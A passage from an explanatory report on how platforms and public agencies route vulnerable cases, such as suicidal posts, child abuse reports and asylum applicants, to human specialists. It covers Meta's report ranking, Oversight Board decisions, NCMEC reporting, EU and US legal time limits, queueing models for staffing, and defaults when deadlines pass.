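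Removing a post and getting help for its author are separate decisions. If the software removes the girl's post and nobody escalates it, her friends can no longer see that she is in danger, and no one else has been told.

A sexual image of a child usually goes through fewer steps. American companies that become aware of such images must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house that passes reports to the police. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) notes that platforms submit many of these reports automatically, typically when a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, matches a known image of abuse.

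Specialists are still involved, but earlier. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. The software then applies their decision to every copy. This works because a copy of an abuse image is still an abuse image. It wouldn't work for a sentence about not being here tomorrow, which could come from a girl in danger or one going on holiday.

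### Ranking by severity, spread and likelihood

Facebook used to review reports largely in the order in which they arrived. Meta now ranks them by three factors:

- severity, meaning how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline;
- virality, meaning how quickly people are sharing it; and
- the likelihood that it breaks the rules.

In a 2020 briefing that NDTV reported, a Facebook product manager gave suicide, terrorism and child sexual abuse as examples of severe harm, and spam as an example of a less urgent problem.

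In arguing for ranking, Meta says reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, many about trivial or plainly acceptable posts. A suicidal post may wait behind thousands of spam complaints in a queue ordered by time of arrival, though every report eventually reaches the front. In a ranked queue, new reports can keep overtaking an old one until the platform drops it without review.

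King and Gotimer wrote that reviewers would become less likely to see lower-severity reports about posts that few people were viewing. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* found in 2023 that Facebook was still telling some users that it had too many reports to review theirs. Meta would not say how many reports it closed for this reason. Low-ranked reports are therefore closed without human review by default.

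Meta names the three factors but does not explain how it combines them. Suppose a platform simply multiplies a severity score from 1 to 100 by the expected number of viewers and the likelihood of a violation. Four reports arrive in this order:

| Report | Severity | Expected viewers | Likelihood | Score | Place in ranked queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam advertisement | 1 | 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 | 2nd |
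| Death threat in a private message | 100 | 1 | 80% | 80 | 4th |
| Coded encouragement of suicide in a small group | 80 | 50 | 5% | 200 | 3rd |
| Video of a beating | 40 | 100,000 | 70% | 2,800,000 | 1st |

The ranking moves the video from last place to first, as intended, but it also moves the death threat from second place to last, behind the spam.

Multiplying by the number of viewers makes sense when each viewer suffers some of the harm, as with a gruesome video, but a death threat endangers one person however many people read it. The platform could send every report above a certain severity to specialists, regardless of how far the post has spread. Meta may already do something similar, since it says it prioritises severe content with the potential for offline harm as well as content that is spreading quickly. This would get the private threat to a specialist, but it would help with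 coded language only if the software recognised that the post was severe.

### Signals that score low

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that "hang themselves" and the words "spring cleaning". The user's profile said "I am a transphobe". According to the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, 11 people reported the post a total of 12 times. Meta's software closed 10 of the reports without human review, partly because the post, which had drawn fewer than 50 reactions, had low scores for severity and virality.

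The other two reports reached human reviewers, who found no violation. Meta said these reviewers had the training and tools to act on hate speech as well as suicide content, but neither escalated the post. Three users then appealed. One appeal reached a reviewer, who upheld the decision, and Meta closed the other two without human review. Meta removed the post only after the Board had taken the case.

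Better ranking alone would not have fixed this, because three reviewers saw the post and left it up. Meta told the Board that the reviewers had applied its internal guidance correctly. The guidance did not make clear that a flag could represent a group of people, so a reviewer could read the post as a joke about curtains. The Board also suggested that the software could have considered the profile when scoring severity.

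The likelihood of a violation is also a poor guide because a person in danger may not have broken any rule. Meta generally allows people to say that they have harmed themselves or considered suicide, though it hides such posts from under-18s and sends the author information about support. A classifier can correctly find no violation in the 15-year-old's post even if she is in danger. Platforms therefore need a separate measure of danger to the author. Meta ranks posts about suicide highly, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review*, and this ranking may partly serve as such a measure.

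Staffing can also keep a case from reaching a person who understands it. In a decision about a different kind of post, the Oversight Board reported that Meta had not given the post a further human review "due to the capacity allocated to the market". The post also had a lower priority score than others in the queue, which was for posts that Meta might have removed by mistake. In mid-2022, fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that queue, and they also worked on others. Equally severe posts may therefore get a review in one language and not in another.

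Mass reporting worsens the shortage of reviewer time. If 500 people report an activist's post as part of a campaign, and a reviewer spends one minute on each report, the reports take more than eight hours to review. Meta limits this by merging or closing duplicate reports, but duplicates can contain information. In the Polish case, none of the reports or appeals that called the post hate speech reached a human reviewer, while some of those about suicide did. A platform could combine the reports into one job that lists every reason people gave. It should be more careful about ranking a post higher because it has more reports, since that would reward organised campaigns.

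### Appeals and the specialists who came late

An appeal gives the platform a second chance to find a mistake, but a badly chosen default can waste that chance. The Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025) describes two Instagram users in the United States who posted during an awareness week. One told the story of her own eating disorder, and the other, a mental health professional, gave advice on how to talk about people's weight. Meta's software flagged both posts, and human reviewers decided the posts promoted eating disorders. The second post's reviewer could see only one image from the series.

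Both users appealed, and in each case a new reviewer found no violation. Meta then sent the posts for another review, but the images failed to load in the reviewers' software. With that review incomplete, Meta left the removals in place despite the earlier finding. Meta's subject matter experts examined the posts only when the Board selected the cases. They concluded that neither post broke the rules, and Meta restored both.

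The default should have been the opposite, or at least to retry the review, because a technical failure gives no information about whether a post is harmful.

The Board chooses which cases it hears, so its decisions can show how a system fails but not how often. They also involve users persistent enough to appeal twice, which someone in the middle of a crisis is less likely to do.

Meta's cross-check system gives some users extra protection from moderation mistakes by keeping lists of accounts and pages whose posts get additional review when software flags them. Since 2020, Meta has ranked most of these cases by the sensitivity of the account, the severity of the alleged violation and the severity of the penalty, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. This is a fixed-category trigger, but the category is not vulnerability. A similar list of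 vulnerable users would be harder to compile because most of them have never told the platform they are vulnerable, and a leak would be dangerous.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement at the complaint stage. Under Article 20, platforms must give users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, whether the platform restricted their post or left up one they reported. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Most small companies are exempt.

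These duties began to apply to Facebook in late August 2023, a few months after the Polish post. Meta would now find it hard to justify closing two of three such appeals without human involvement. But Article 20 does not require a person to make the first decision or a specialist in suicide or child protection to handle the complaint. A general reviewer following the same guidance could still have left the Polish post up.

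Article 18 requires a hosting company to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The duty applies regardless of the number of viewers, so it covers a death threat that only one person has seen. It begins only when the company becomes "aware", and it is less clear whether a company is aware of a report that only its software has processed.

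Article 18 also applies only when there is a suspected crime. A person who is thinking about suicide is usually not committing a crime, so the article generally does not require a platform to call for help, although it may apply if someone else is encouraging the suicide. Platforms that contact emergency services about suicidal users often do so under their own policies.

The Act also requires platforms to publish figures on their use of automation, on complaints and on how many decisions they reversed. Readers can easily misinterpret the reversal rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users complain about 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 6,000. It has reversed 30 percent of the challenged removals, but only 0.6 percent of all removals. The error rate could be higher than 0.6 percent, because many people with good grounds never complain, and far below 30 percent,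 because people complain most about the worst decisions.

### When a person's age is unclear

A reviewer often can't tell whether the person in a sexual image is 17 or 19. *Meta's content moderation allegedly misclassifies some cases of child sexual abuse* (Keller, 2022) reported that a training document for Meta's moderators at Accenture, a contractor, included the instruction to "err on the side of an adult" when they were unsure. Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, confirmed the policy.

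Under this default, a moderator's doubt about age was enough to keep a sexual image from being reported to the authorities. Engadget explained that Facebook might remove a sexual image of an adult but would not report it.

Suppose moderators see 1,000 images of people whose age is unclear, and 300 of them show children. If they treat everyone as an adult, they miss 300 children and make no needless reports, whereas if they treat everyone as a child, they miss none and make 700 needless reports. Under the rule that a case is worth referring when *p* > *c* / *B*, treating everyone as an adult makes sense only if the total burden of a report exceeds 30 percent of the harm it prevents in a true case.

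Davis defended the policy by saying that a mistaken report of child abuse could be "life-changing" for the user. Meta also argued that false reports could hinder the investigation of real abuse. The law required companies to report "apparent" abuse material without defining the word, and legal experts told Keller that a company could face legal trouble for reporting too little or too much. Apple, Snap and TikTok, by contrast, said they reported images when in doubt, according to The Independent's *Facebook could be letting inappropriate pictures of children through moderation, report alleges*.

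EU asylum law also treats a person as a child when their age is in doubt, but a platform can't simply copy that rule, because the right default depends on the consequences of a mistake. An adult whom an asylum office treats as a child mostly gains protection, while reporting an adult's image as child abuse can lead to a police investigation of whoever posted it.

Moderators' incentives reinforced the default. Some told reporters that they got poor performance reviews for making too many mistaken reports, and one said the team eventually stopped raising doubtful cases. Moderators also judged age partly by stages of puberty that a paediatrician described in the 1960s, which were never meant to establish a person's age. *Internet.gov*, a law review article whose author interviewed three current and former Facebook moderators, called the process scientifically invalid and potentially racially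 biased.

A platform could avoid both defaults by sending doubtful images to a specialist with more time and access to other evidence, such as the account's history. This would add 1,000 reviews in this example, but these are the images for which a closer look could change the decision.

Meta has more recently tended to report suspected cases in private conversations. Its 2026 letter says that when it investigates possible exploitation and its software estimates that a user is probably a child, it reports the case even if the account lists an age of 18 or over. The police complained that they could not get court permission to obtain records because these reports did not explain why Meta thought the user was a child. Meta has since added an explanation and at least 30 messages from the conversation to its reports. In December 2025, it also introduced a label for cases where only the software's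 estimate suggests the user is a child.

### Too many reports to the clearing house

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all of them from companies. It escalated just over 53,000 of these, about one in 400, to the police as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger, and needless reports make the children in those cases harder to find.

Amazon's AI division produced the most extreme example. It sent about 1.1 million reports after scanning material for AI training, and none contained information about a suspect or a location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Amazon staff later reviewed the reports and found that 99.6 percent were false positives, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse material,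 or about one in 250. Vulnerable people make up about the same share of the unreferred cases in the invented office. Amazon now has people check material from the public web before reporting it.

Meta sent nearly 11 million reports, more than half of the total. NCMEC found quality or consistency problems in its nearly 1.2 million reports about child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Police closed 28 percent of Facebook reports and 36 percent of Instagram reports because the reports contained too little information to open an investigation, according to The Washington Times (2026). Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* recounts an investigator's testimony in New Mexico that tips from Meta had doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that many lacked essential material or did not describe a crime.

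Part of the increase came from a 2024 law that required companies to report enticement and trafficking as well as abuse images. Officers suspect Meta's software flags too much because the company wants to avoid penalties. But NCMEC says the new trafficking reports give a more realistic picture of how many children are affected.

The receiving organisation can also cause needless referrals. Meta says in its letter that it and NCMEC created a category for less serious sexual conversations in September 2025, so that NCMEC would not send those reports directly to police task forces. In January 2026 Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them there anyway. By Meta's account, fixing the error cut reports to the task forces, excluding those about abuse images, by about 45 percent. Meta wrote the letter to defend itself against public criticism, but this claim is specific enough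 for NCMEC to contest if it is wrong.

The same dispute also shows the risk of reducing reports too far. NCMEC said that on 11 occasions Meta had failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to limit such escalations to the most urgent cases. Both statements can be true, because a stricter threshold misses more children. Eleven is probably an undercount, since NCMEC could presumably find these children only in conversations that Meta had already sent it for another reason.

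Meta has since changed its training and its escalation rules for suicidal children. In August 2026, NCMEC said all eight companies Grassley had questioned had significantly improved their reports. Several did so by adding information they already had. xAI, for example, resubmitted its earlier reports with details about the users and their locations. More than 90 percent of those reports had originally been unusable.

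### Replacing reviewers with AI

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors, as RTÉ reported. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company wanted to raise that share above 90 percent for certain kinds of content by the end of the year. The target refers to the share of review work on that content, so it does not mean that Meta planned to dismiss 90 percent of its reviewers.

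Platforms have a good case for automating some of this work. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports Meta's argument that AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and can respond faster to events. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did. Sparing people from graphic material matters too. Of the 26.3 million videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, only 28 percent were unique. If software identifies the copies, nobody has to watch the same child's abuse repeatedly, and analysts can spend their time on children who may still be in danger.

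The evidence on harder cases is less encouraging. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed legitimate posts. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that some teams had lost half their staff, and that employees said it had become harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Some of that rise may be because more people know about the group.

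Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. The employees and the company could both be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more in the cases where a mistake is most likely to leave someone in danger. In a hypothetical example, human reviewers make 10,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions and AI makes 8,700, which is 13 percent fewer. But in the 1,000 of those decisions that involve coded threats or distress in less common languages, people make 200 mistakes and AI makes 600. The Oversight Board has repeatedly asked Meta to publish error rates by country and language, which would help to settle the question.

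Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok is replacing moderators with AI. In *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026), a former Meta trainer says that human reviewers remain essential for protecting children.

According to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*, Meta says people will still make the most complex and serious decisions, including reports to law enforcement. But as AI replaces general reviewers, it increasingly determines which cases reach the people who make those decisions. Keeping the general reviewers would not be enough if they still had only a few seconds and the same guidance. In the Polish case, three general reviewers saw the post, but it was removed only after the Oversight Board intervened.

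## Setting time limits and staffing the specialist queue

A correct referral can still fail if the specialist sees the case too late. An office that sets time limits also needs enough specialists to meet them. Without enough specialists, the limits mostly lead to late or hurried decisions.

### Four clocks

"Response time" can mean several different delays, which an office should measure separately:

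- **Time to detect** runs from the arrival of a case until a trigger fires.
- **Time to first human contact** runs from the referral until a specialist speaks to the person or sees them.
- **Time to decision** runs from the referral until the specialist decides.
- **Time to reassess** runs from the last look at a case until someone checks whether the facts have changed.

The torture survivor who spoke to a nurse on day 25 had gone undetected until then, and a faster specialist could not have shortened that delay. In Pittsburgh, the caseworker had to see the children within 24 hours but needed two months to learn about the mother's failed drug tests. EU asylum law sets separate limits of 30 days to assess an applicant's needs and three months to decide an accelerated claim.

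An agency can meet one time limit more often while meeting another less often. The child welfare agency in Clark County, Nevada, aims to answer most hotline calls within five minutes and to start each investigation within a time that depends on its priority. Clark County (2025) reports figures for January to May. May was the best month for answering calls on time (81 percent) and the worst for starting investigations on time (79 percent), while February was the worst for calls (66 percent) and the best for investigations (86 percent). Five months are too few to show that one caused the other, but a manager who looked only at the calls would have thought the service was getting faster.

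### Where a limit starts and stops

American states set their own limits for the first visit after a report of child abuse, and they start counting at different moments. Missouri Children's Division's *Child Welfare Manual* (2019) counts from the call. Florida Department of Children and Families' *Investigation Response Times* (2024) counts from when the hotline decides to send an investigator. Kansas Department for Children and Families' *Criteria for Establishing Response Times* counts its longer limit from when the agency accepts the report and leaves out weekends and state holidays.

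Suppose a teacher calls at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the agency accepts the report at 7 p.m. A 72-hour limit would end at 5 p.m. on Monday under Missouri's rule and at 7 p.m. on Wednesday under the Kansas rule.

The table adds limits from the Iowa Department of Health and Human Services' *Child Protective Services Assessment* (2024), the Rhode Island Code of Regulations and the Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' *Assigned Response Time* (2026). It also includes two limits for online platforms, one from the European Union's regulation on terrorist content and one from the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown.

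| Set by | Kind of case | Limit | Clock starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Department of Health and Human Services | Immediate threat to a child; most others | 1 hour; 24 hours | Receipt of the report |
| Rhode Island Code of Regulations | Top-priority child abuse report | 30 minutes to process; 2 hours to respond | End of the call; receipt of the report |
| Missouri Children's Division | Child abuse report, by priority | 3, 24 or 72 hours | The call |
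| Florida Department of Children and Families | Child abuse report, by priority | 4 or 24 hours | The intake decision |
| Georgia Division of Family and Children Services | Present or impending danger; no safety threat | 24 hours; 5 weekdays | Receipt of the report |
| Kansas Department for Children and Families | Report that needs no same-day response | 72 hours, without weekends and holidays | Acceptance of the report |
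| European Union | Terrorist content | 1 hour | Receipt of an official removal order |
| U.S. Congress | Intimate images | 48 hours | Receipt of a valid request |

What counts as meeting the time limit matters as much. Missouri requires workers to see the alleged victims face to face. Florida requires only an attempt within the limit, followed by daily attempts if the first one fails. In Rhode Island, an investigation counts as started when the investigator contacts, or tries to contact, anyone associated with it, so an unanswered phone call might be enough. Georgia distinguishes "immediate" reports from "24 hours" reports but gives both the same 24-hour window.

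The one-hour rule for terrorist content, apparently the strictest limit for a platform, covers only the time to carry out a national authority's order. The authority has already found the post and decided that it is illegal. If the order contains obvious errors or too little information, the hour starts only after the authority has clarified it.

Under the American law, the platform must both decide and act within 48 hours. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that it was published without consent, and contact details. If the request is incomplete, the 48 hours may never start. This is a problem for someone too distressed to fill in a form, although the law lets an authorised person act on her behalf. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces these duties, advises platforms to give each request a number and explain any refusal.

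Response times can be much longer than the limits for urgent cases suggest. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), a US federal report, gives the time from when an agency receives a report to the first face-to-face contact with the child or another person who can provide information. The mean of 44 states' averages was 102 hours, and the median was 69 hours. Response times rose from the previous year in 28 states and fell in 13. States that explained an increase cited better record-keeping, efforts to clear a backlog, staff shortages and high turnover.

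States' average response times are hard to compare because states differ in which reports they accept and how many of those they treat as urgent. For 2024, the Children's Bureau's *New York* page gives a mean of 12.4 hours, while the Bureau's figure for Wisconsin is 106.6 hours. The share of cases seen within their own time limit is more informative. According to Washington State Department of Children, Youth, and Families' *Timely CPS Response*, workers saw 81.3 percent of children in emergency reports within 24 hours in fiscal 2023, and 89.4 percent of children in other reports within 72 hours in fiscal 2022.

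### How many specialists the office needs

The invented office refers 650 cases a month to specialists, or about 31 a day over 21 working days. If each specialist closes 8 cases in an eight-hour day, four specialists can close 32, which seems to be enough.

It is not enough, because cases do not arrive evenly and some take longer than others. Specialists sometimes run out of work in a quiet hour, and they can't save that time for a busy one. The standard way to estimate the resulting wait is a model called the M/M/c queue. The first M means that cases arrive at random around a steady average rate. The second means that review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The *c* is the number of specialists, who share one queue. The calculation uses these quantities:

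- *λ*, the number of cases that arrive per hour, is 31/8 = 3.875.
- *μ*, the number of cases one specialist closes per hour, is 1.
- *A* = *λ*/*μ* = 3.875 is the amount of work arriving, measured in full-time specialists.
- *ρ* = *A*/*c* is the share of their time that specialists are busy. With four specialists it is 3.875/4, or about 97 percent. If it reached 100 percent, the queue would grow without limit.

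The Erlang C formula, which TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models* sets out, gives the probability *C* that a new case finds every specialist busy:

*C* = *X* / (*S* + *X*), where *X* = (*A*^*c* / *c*!) × 1/(1 − *ρ*)

Here *c*! means *c* multiplied by every smaller whole number, so 4! is 24. *S* is the sum of *A*^*k* / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. With four specialists:

- *S* = 1 + 3.875 + 7.508 + 9.698 = 22.08
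- *X* = 9.395 / 0.03125 = 300.6
- *C* = 300.6 / 322.7 = 0.932

The mean wait is *C* / (*cμ* − *λ*), the chance of having to wait divided by the spare capacity per hour. That gives 0.932/0.125, or about 7.5 working hours. With five specialists, *C* falls to 0.507 and the spare capacity rises to 1.125 cases an hour, so the mean wait falls to 27 minutes.

| Specialists | Time busy | Cases that have to wait | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 8 working hours |
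|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 93% | 7.5 hours | 34% |
| 5 | 78% | 51% | 27 minutes | Under 0.1% |
| 6 | 65% | 26% | 7 minutes | Under 0.1% |

Adding a fifth specialist increases the staff by a quarter and cuts the mean wait by about 94 percent. Adding a sixth cuts it by only another 20 minutes. With five, specialists are idle for 22 percent of the day. That idle time keeps the queue short, so removing the fifth specialist to reduce it would make the wait much longer.

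If one of the four specialists is ill for a day, the team needs about seven working days to catch up. The other three close 24 cases that day while 31 arrive, so the backlog grows by 7, and the full team can close only one more case a day than arrives.

The model leaves out bursts of referrals, for example on a Monday morning, which make waits longer. It also leaves out specialists' leave and differences in their speed. Its results are long-run averages, and a team that is busy 97 percent of the time can take months to settle at its average. In the model, specialists work at the same speed however long the queue is, but in practice they may hurry when it grows. The model also counts only working hours, so a case that arrives at 3 p.m. on a Friday and waits 7.5 hours by that count reaches a specialist on Monday afternoon, which may be far too late for a suicidal person.

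### Who waits longer because of a priority lane

The office can let urgent cases go first. If 6 of the 31 daily referrals are urgent, and each of the four specialists finishes the current case before taking the next urgent one, the mean wait for urgent cases falls to about 17 minutes. The mean wait for the other 25 rises from 7.5 hours to 9.2. The mean across all cases does not change, because specialists see the same cases in a different order.

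About 8 of the 31 people referred each day are vulnerable. Even if the lane takes only vulnerable people, two vulnerable people a day wait longer than they did before. They are likely to be those whose danger is hardest to see in the file, such as an applicant who hasn't yet mentioned being tortured.

The lane also loses much of its value if staff use it too often. If they mark 25 of the 31 cases as urgent, urgent cases wait about an hour and the remaining six wait 34 hours, or more than four working days. Frontline workers have a reason to overuse the lane because nobody blames them for marking a case as urgent. The office can limit how long an ordinary case waits by moving it into the lane after a fixed time, but if too many cases reach that point, the lane will become as slow as the ordinary queue.

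### When the threshold moves with the backlog

The office can also respond to a long queue by referring fewer cases. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the software refers a case when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the marginal cost of referral. This works like the office's own rule, except that the marginal cost includes the delay that one more case causes for others in the queue, as well as the cost of the review. That delay grows with the backlog, so the threshold for referral rises on busy days.

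When the invented office's queue is empty, one more referral adds a burden of about 1 review, and the usual threshold of 1/20, or 5 percent, applies. If one more referral on a busy day also causes delay equivalent to 3 reviews, the added burden is 4 reviews and the threshold rises to 4/20, or 20 percent. The model also limits the queue's length. Once the queue is full, the software cannot refer anyone, however likely it is to be wrong.

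Taking account of the queue lowers total costs when experts are scarce. Saketos and colleagues used 50,000 medical exam questions to compare their method with one that ignored the queue. Their method had no advantage when experts cleared every referral before the next question arrived, but it did better when experts were slower and cases piled up.

The rule is troubling for vulnerable people because a woman with a 10 percent probability of being vulnerable gets a specialist if she applies on a quiet Tuesday but not if she applies on a busy Monday. Referring her on Monday would delay other people, some of whom are also vulnerable, but this justifies the rule only if the office has measured the harm from delay correctly. The model assigns every waiting case the same harm per hour, even though delay harms someone in danger far more than someone with a crooked letter.

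If an office raises its referral threshold as the queue grows, it may deny specialist review to more people just when more of them need it. After a coup, for example, an asylum office may receive more applications and more torture survivors at the same time. Raising the threshold can also hide a staff shortage. Managers would notice a growing queue, but a higher threshold keeps the queue short while increasing the number of missed cases, which nobody counts automatically.

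### Protecting people on busy days

A **fixed floor** is a rule that the office always refers certain cases, whatever the backlog. Child Welfare Monitor describes an American example, Benji's Law, which a state governor signed in April 2026. If a professional legally required to report abuse says that the parent of a child aged one or younger has any of four listed risk factors, the agency must check the claim against records within 12 hours. If the records confirm it, an investigator must see the child immediately. Missouri's hotline staff also work with a kind of floor. They can raise a report to an emergency when a field worker has seen the danger, but only the county office can lower a report they have screened as an emergency, using further information.

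A floor guarantees a place in the queue but not a short wait. If there are too few specialists, cases that would have been missed will be reviewed late instead. That is still an improvement, because managers can count late cases and use the number to ask for more staff.

**Reserved capacity** sets aside specialists for urgent cases. It can make every case wait longer than a priority lane would, although it sounds safer. Suppose the office has five specialists and reserves one for the six urgent cases a day. That specialist is busy 75 percent of the time, so urgent cases wait 3 hours on average, often while a colleague is free. The other 25 cases wait 39 minutes. If all five specialists share the work and take urgent cases first, urgent cases wait 7 minutes and the others 32. Numeric Jungle's *Queueing Lab 2* (2026), an interactive simulation, demonstrates that a shared queue is generally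 faster than separate ones.

Reserving specialists makes more sense when ordinary reviews last for days and can't be interrupted, or when only a few people have the right skill. It is different from promising a share of their time. Wu and colleagues' method enforces each reviewer's share only as a long-run average. It tracks how far each reviewer has gone over that share and makes further assignments to them less likely. An urgent case could therefore miss the best reviewer because that person had already been assigned many cases that morning.

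**Overflow staff** join when the queue passes a set length. In the invented office, a trained fifth person called in only on busy days could prevent most of the long waits. However, temporary staff usually know less than regular staff.

A field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency gives some evidence on how to use overflow staff. In 2023, the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to reduce a backlog of cases against companies. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly assigned 95 analysts to receive their cases from managers or from an algorithm that evened out workloads. Analysts with algorithm-assigned cases were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time, compared with an average on-time rate of about 40 percent. Managers had tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm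 largely ended that pattern, and the drop in on-time completion was concentrated in complex cases. The overall result is only marginally significant, but it suggests that overflow staff should take the simpler cases and that someone who knows the staff should choose those cases.

Most offices would probably do best to refer the most serious cases to a specialist regardless of backlog, use a shared queue with a priority lane, and have overflow staff who are called in automatically when a backlog builds. The office can then adjust the referral threshold for less serious cases as the backlog changes, as long as it records how many people it would have referred on a normal day.

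### When time runs out

Some cases will still reach their limit without a decision. For example, an asylum applicant might ask for a female interviewer and get no answer within the five days the office has set itself.

With **automatic approval**, she gets the interviewer. If the office would have refused, it loses some staff time. The rule also gives the office a reason to answer promptly. But it is dangerous when granting the request could harm someone, as when a violent father asks to have his children returned. It can also reward delay. In Peru, the agency must close a case against a company if it has not decided within nine months of notifying the charges, or twelve with an extension, so a company that expects to lose benefits when the agency is slow.

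With **automatic refusal**, if the office misses the deadline, her interview goes ahead with whoever is available. The delay has no consequences for the office, so it has little reason to meet the next deadline. Meta's handling of the eating disorder posts had the same effect, since the removals stood when the final review failed for technical reasons.

A **hold** postpones the interview until somebody answers. Its effect depends on the situation it prolongs. A hold may give a traumatised applicant time to prepare, but holding a child abuse report leaves the child where she is. Holds also tend to become permanent, so each one needs its own time limit and a date for reassessment.

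In a **transfer upward**, the request goes to a supervisor who must decide by the next day. This keeps a person responsible for the case, but only if the supervisor has time. With four specialists, about a third of the office's referrals wait longer than one working day. A one-day limit could therefore send a supervisor up to 11 cases a day, though the actual number would be lower because each transfer shortens the queue.

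Under the American law on intimate images, victims have to start the transfer themselves. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to report a platform through a government website if it hasn't answered their request within 48 hours. People in crisis are among the least likely to do that, so an office should make the transfer automatic.

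An office can combine these options by provisionally choosing the outcome whose mistakes are easiest to undo and transferring the case at the same time. The EU rules on terrorist content work similarly. The platform removes the post within an hour, while the authority in the platform's home country may spend 72 hours examining an order that came from another member state. If the authority finds that the order seriously breaches the rules or fundamental rights, the platform must restore the post. In the applicant's case, the office would book the female interviewer and ask a supervisor to confirm the booking.

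### What deadlines do to decisions

In the Peruvian experiment, analysts also saw suggested completion dates for a random selection of the 1,405 cases and were free to ignore them. Showing a date raised the chance that an analyst finished the case on time by about 4 percentage points.

That result is only marginally significant too, and the benefit appeared mainly in cases that managers had assigned. Analysts may also have worked on cases with deadlines at the expense of cases without them. Among analysts who got their cases from managers, those with more deadline cases finished more cases overall, which is some evidence against this. But managers had chosen which analysts received the deadline cases, and they may have picked the faster ones. Ferreira and Cermeño León also cite research in which workers procrastinated because a deadline was looser than they expected.

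The researchers found no sign that the dates made decisions worse, as fines, appeals and appeal results were similar with and without them. But those measures exist only for cases that reached the relevant stage, and the agency could not supply another planned measure of quality, the number of corrections to analysts' work. A company with lawyers can also appeal against a careless decision more easily than a three-year-old or a torture survivor can. The experiment therefore supports showing specialists a target date but provides little evidence about strict time limits on decisions about vulnerable people.

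A strict limit can also change which decision a reviewer makes. The FTC (2026) has enforced the 48-hour rule since May 19, 2026, and a platform that breaks it risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The law protects platforms from liability when they remove a lawful image in good faith. The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore advises platforms to err on the side of removal unless the content is clearly lawful. A reviewer with an hour left and an unclear image will probably delete it. That may be the right default for intimate images, since a victim can't undo their spread, but Congress created that default through the penalties as much as the time limit.

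Rushed decisions may harm some groups more than others. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. Its research, which included interviews with experts, does not show how much of this comes from time pressure. An office could check its own records for such an effect by comparing decisions specialists made just before a time limit with similar decisions they made earlier. If courts or supervisors overturn the decisions made near the limit more often, the office needs more specialists or a longer limit.

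Time limits on first contact are safer than time limits on decisions, because a specialist can speak to someone within a day and still take weeks to decide. But contact limits can also distort the work if an agency counts only whether the investigator arrived within 24 hours, because a five-minute visit then counts as much as a careful one.

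## What specialists are shown and how they decide

A specialist who sees a case on time can still decide badly. The summary she receives may leave out the detail that matters, or she may follow a risk score without thinking or ignore it. Most of the evidence comes from child welfare, where researchers have watched workers use scores and transcribed their discussions. A software fault also let researchers see what workers did when the scores were wrong.

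### What a handover should contain

A handover is the note and documents that the frontline passes to the specialist. The table shows what it should contain for the asylum applicant who told a nurse on day 25 that soldiers had tortured her.

| Item | In her handover | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Her own words | What she told the nurse, word for word, and in which language | "Reports past trauma" hides what she disclosed, so she has to repeat it |
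| The trigger | A disclosure to a nurse, not a score | The specialist doesn't know which concern to check |
| What staff have done | An interview on day 15, without support | The specialist trusts the transcript |
| What is unknown | Whether she has scars; whether she wants a female interviewer | A blank looks like a "no" |
| The deadline | Needs assessment due on day 30, decision on day 90 | The specialist books a doctor for day 40 without extending the assessment |
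| The default | The accelerated procedure continues | Waiting looks harmless |

These items come from known failures rather than from experiments. For example, the reviewer who judged a series of Instagram images after seeing only one needed to know that the rest were missing.

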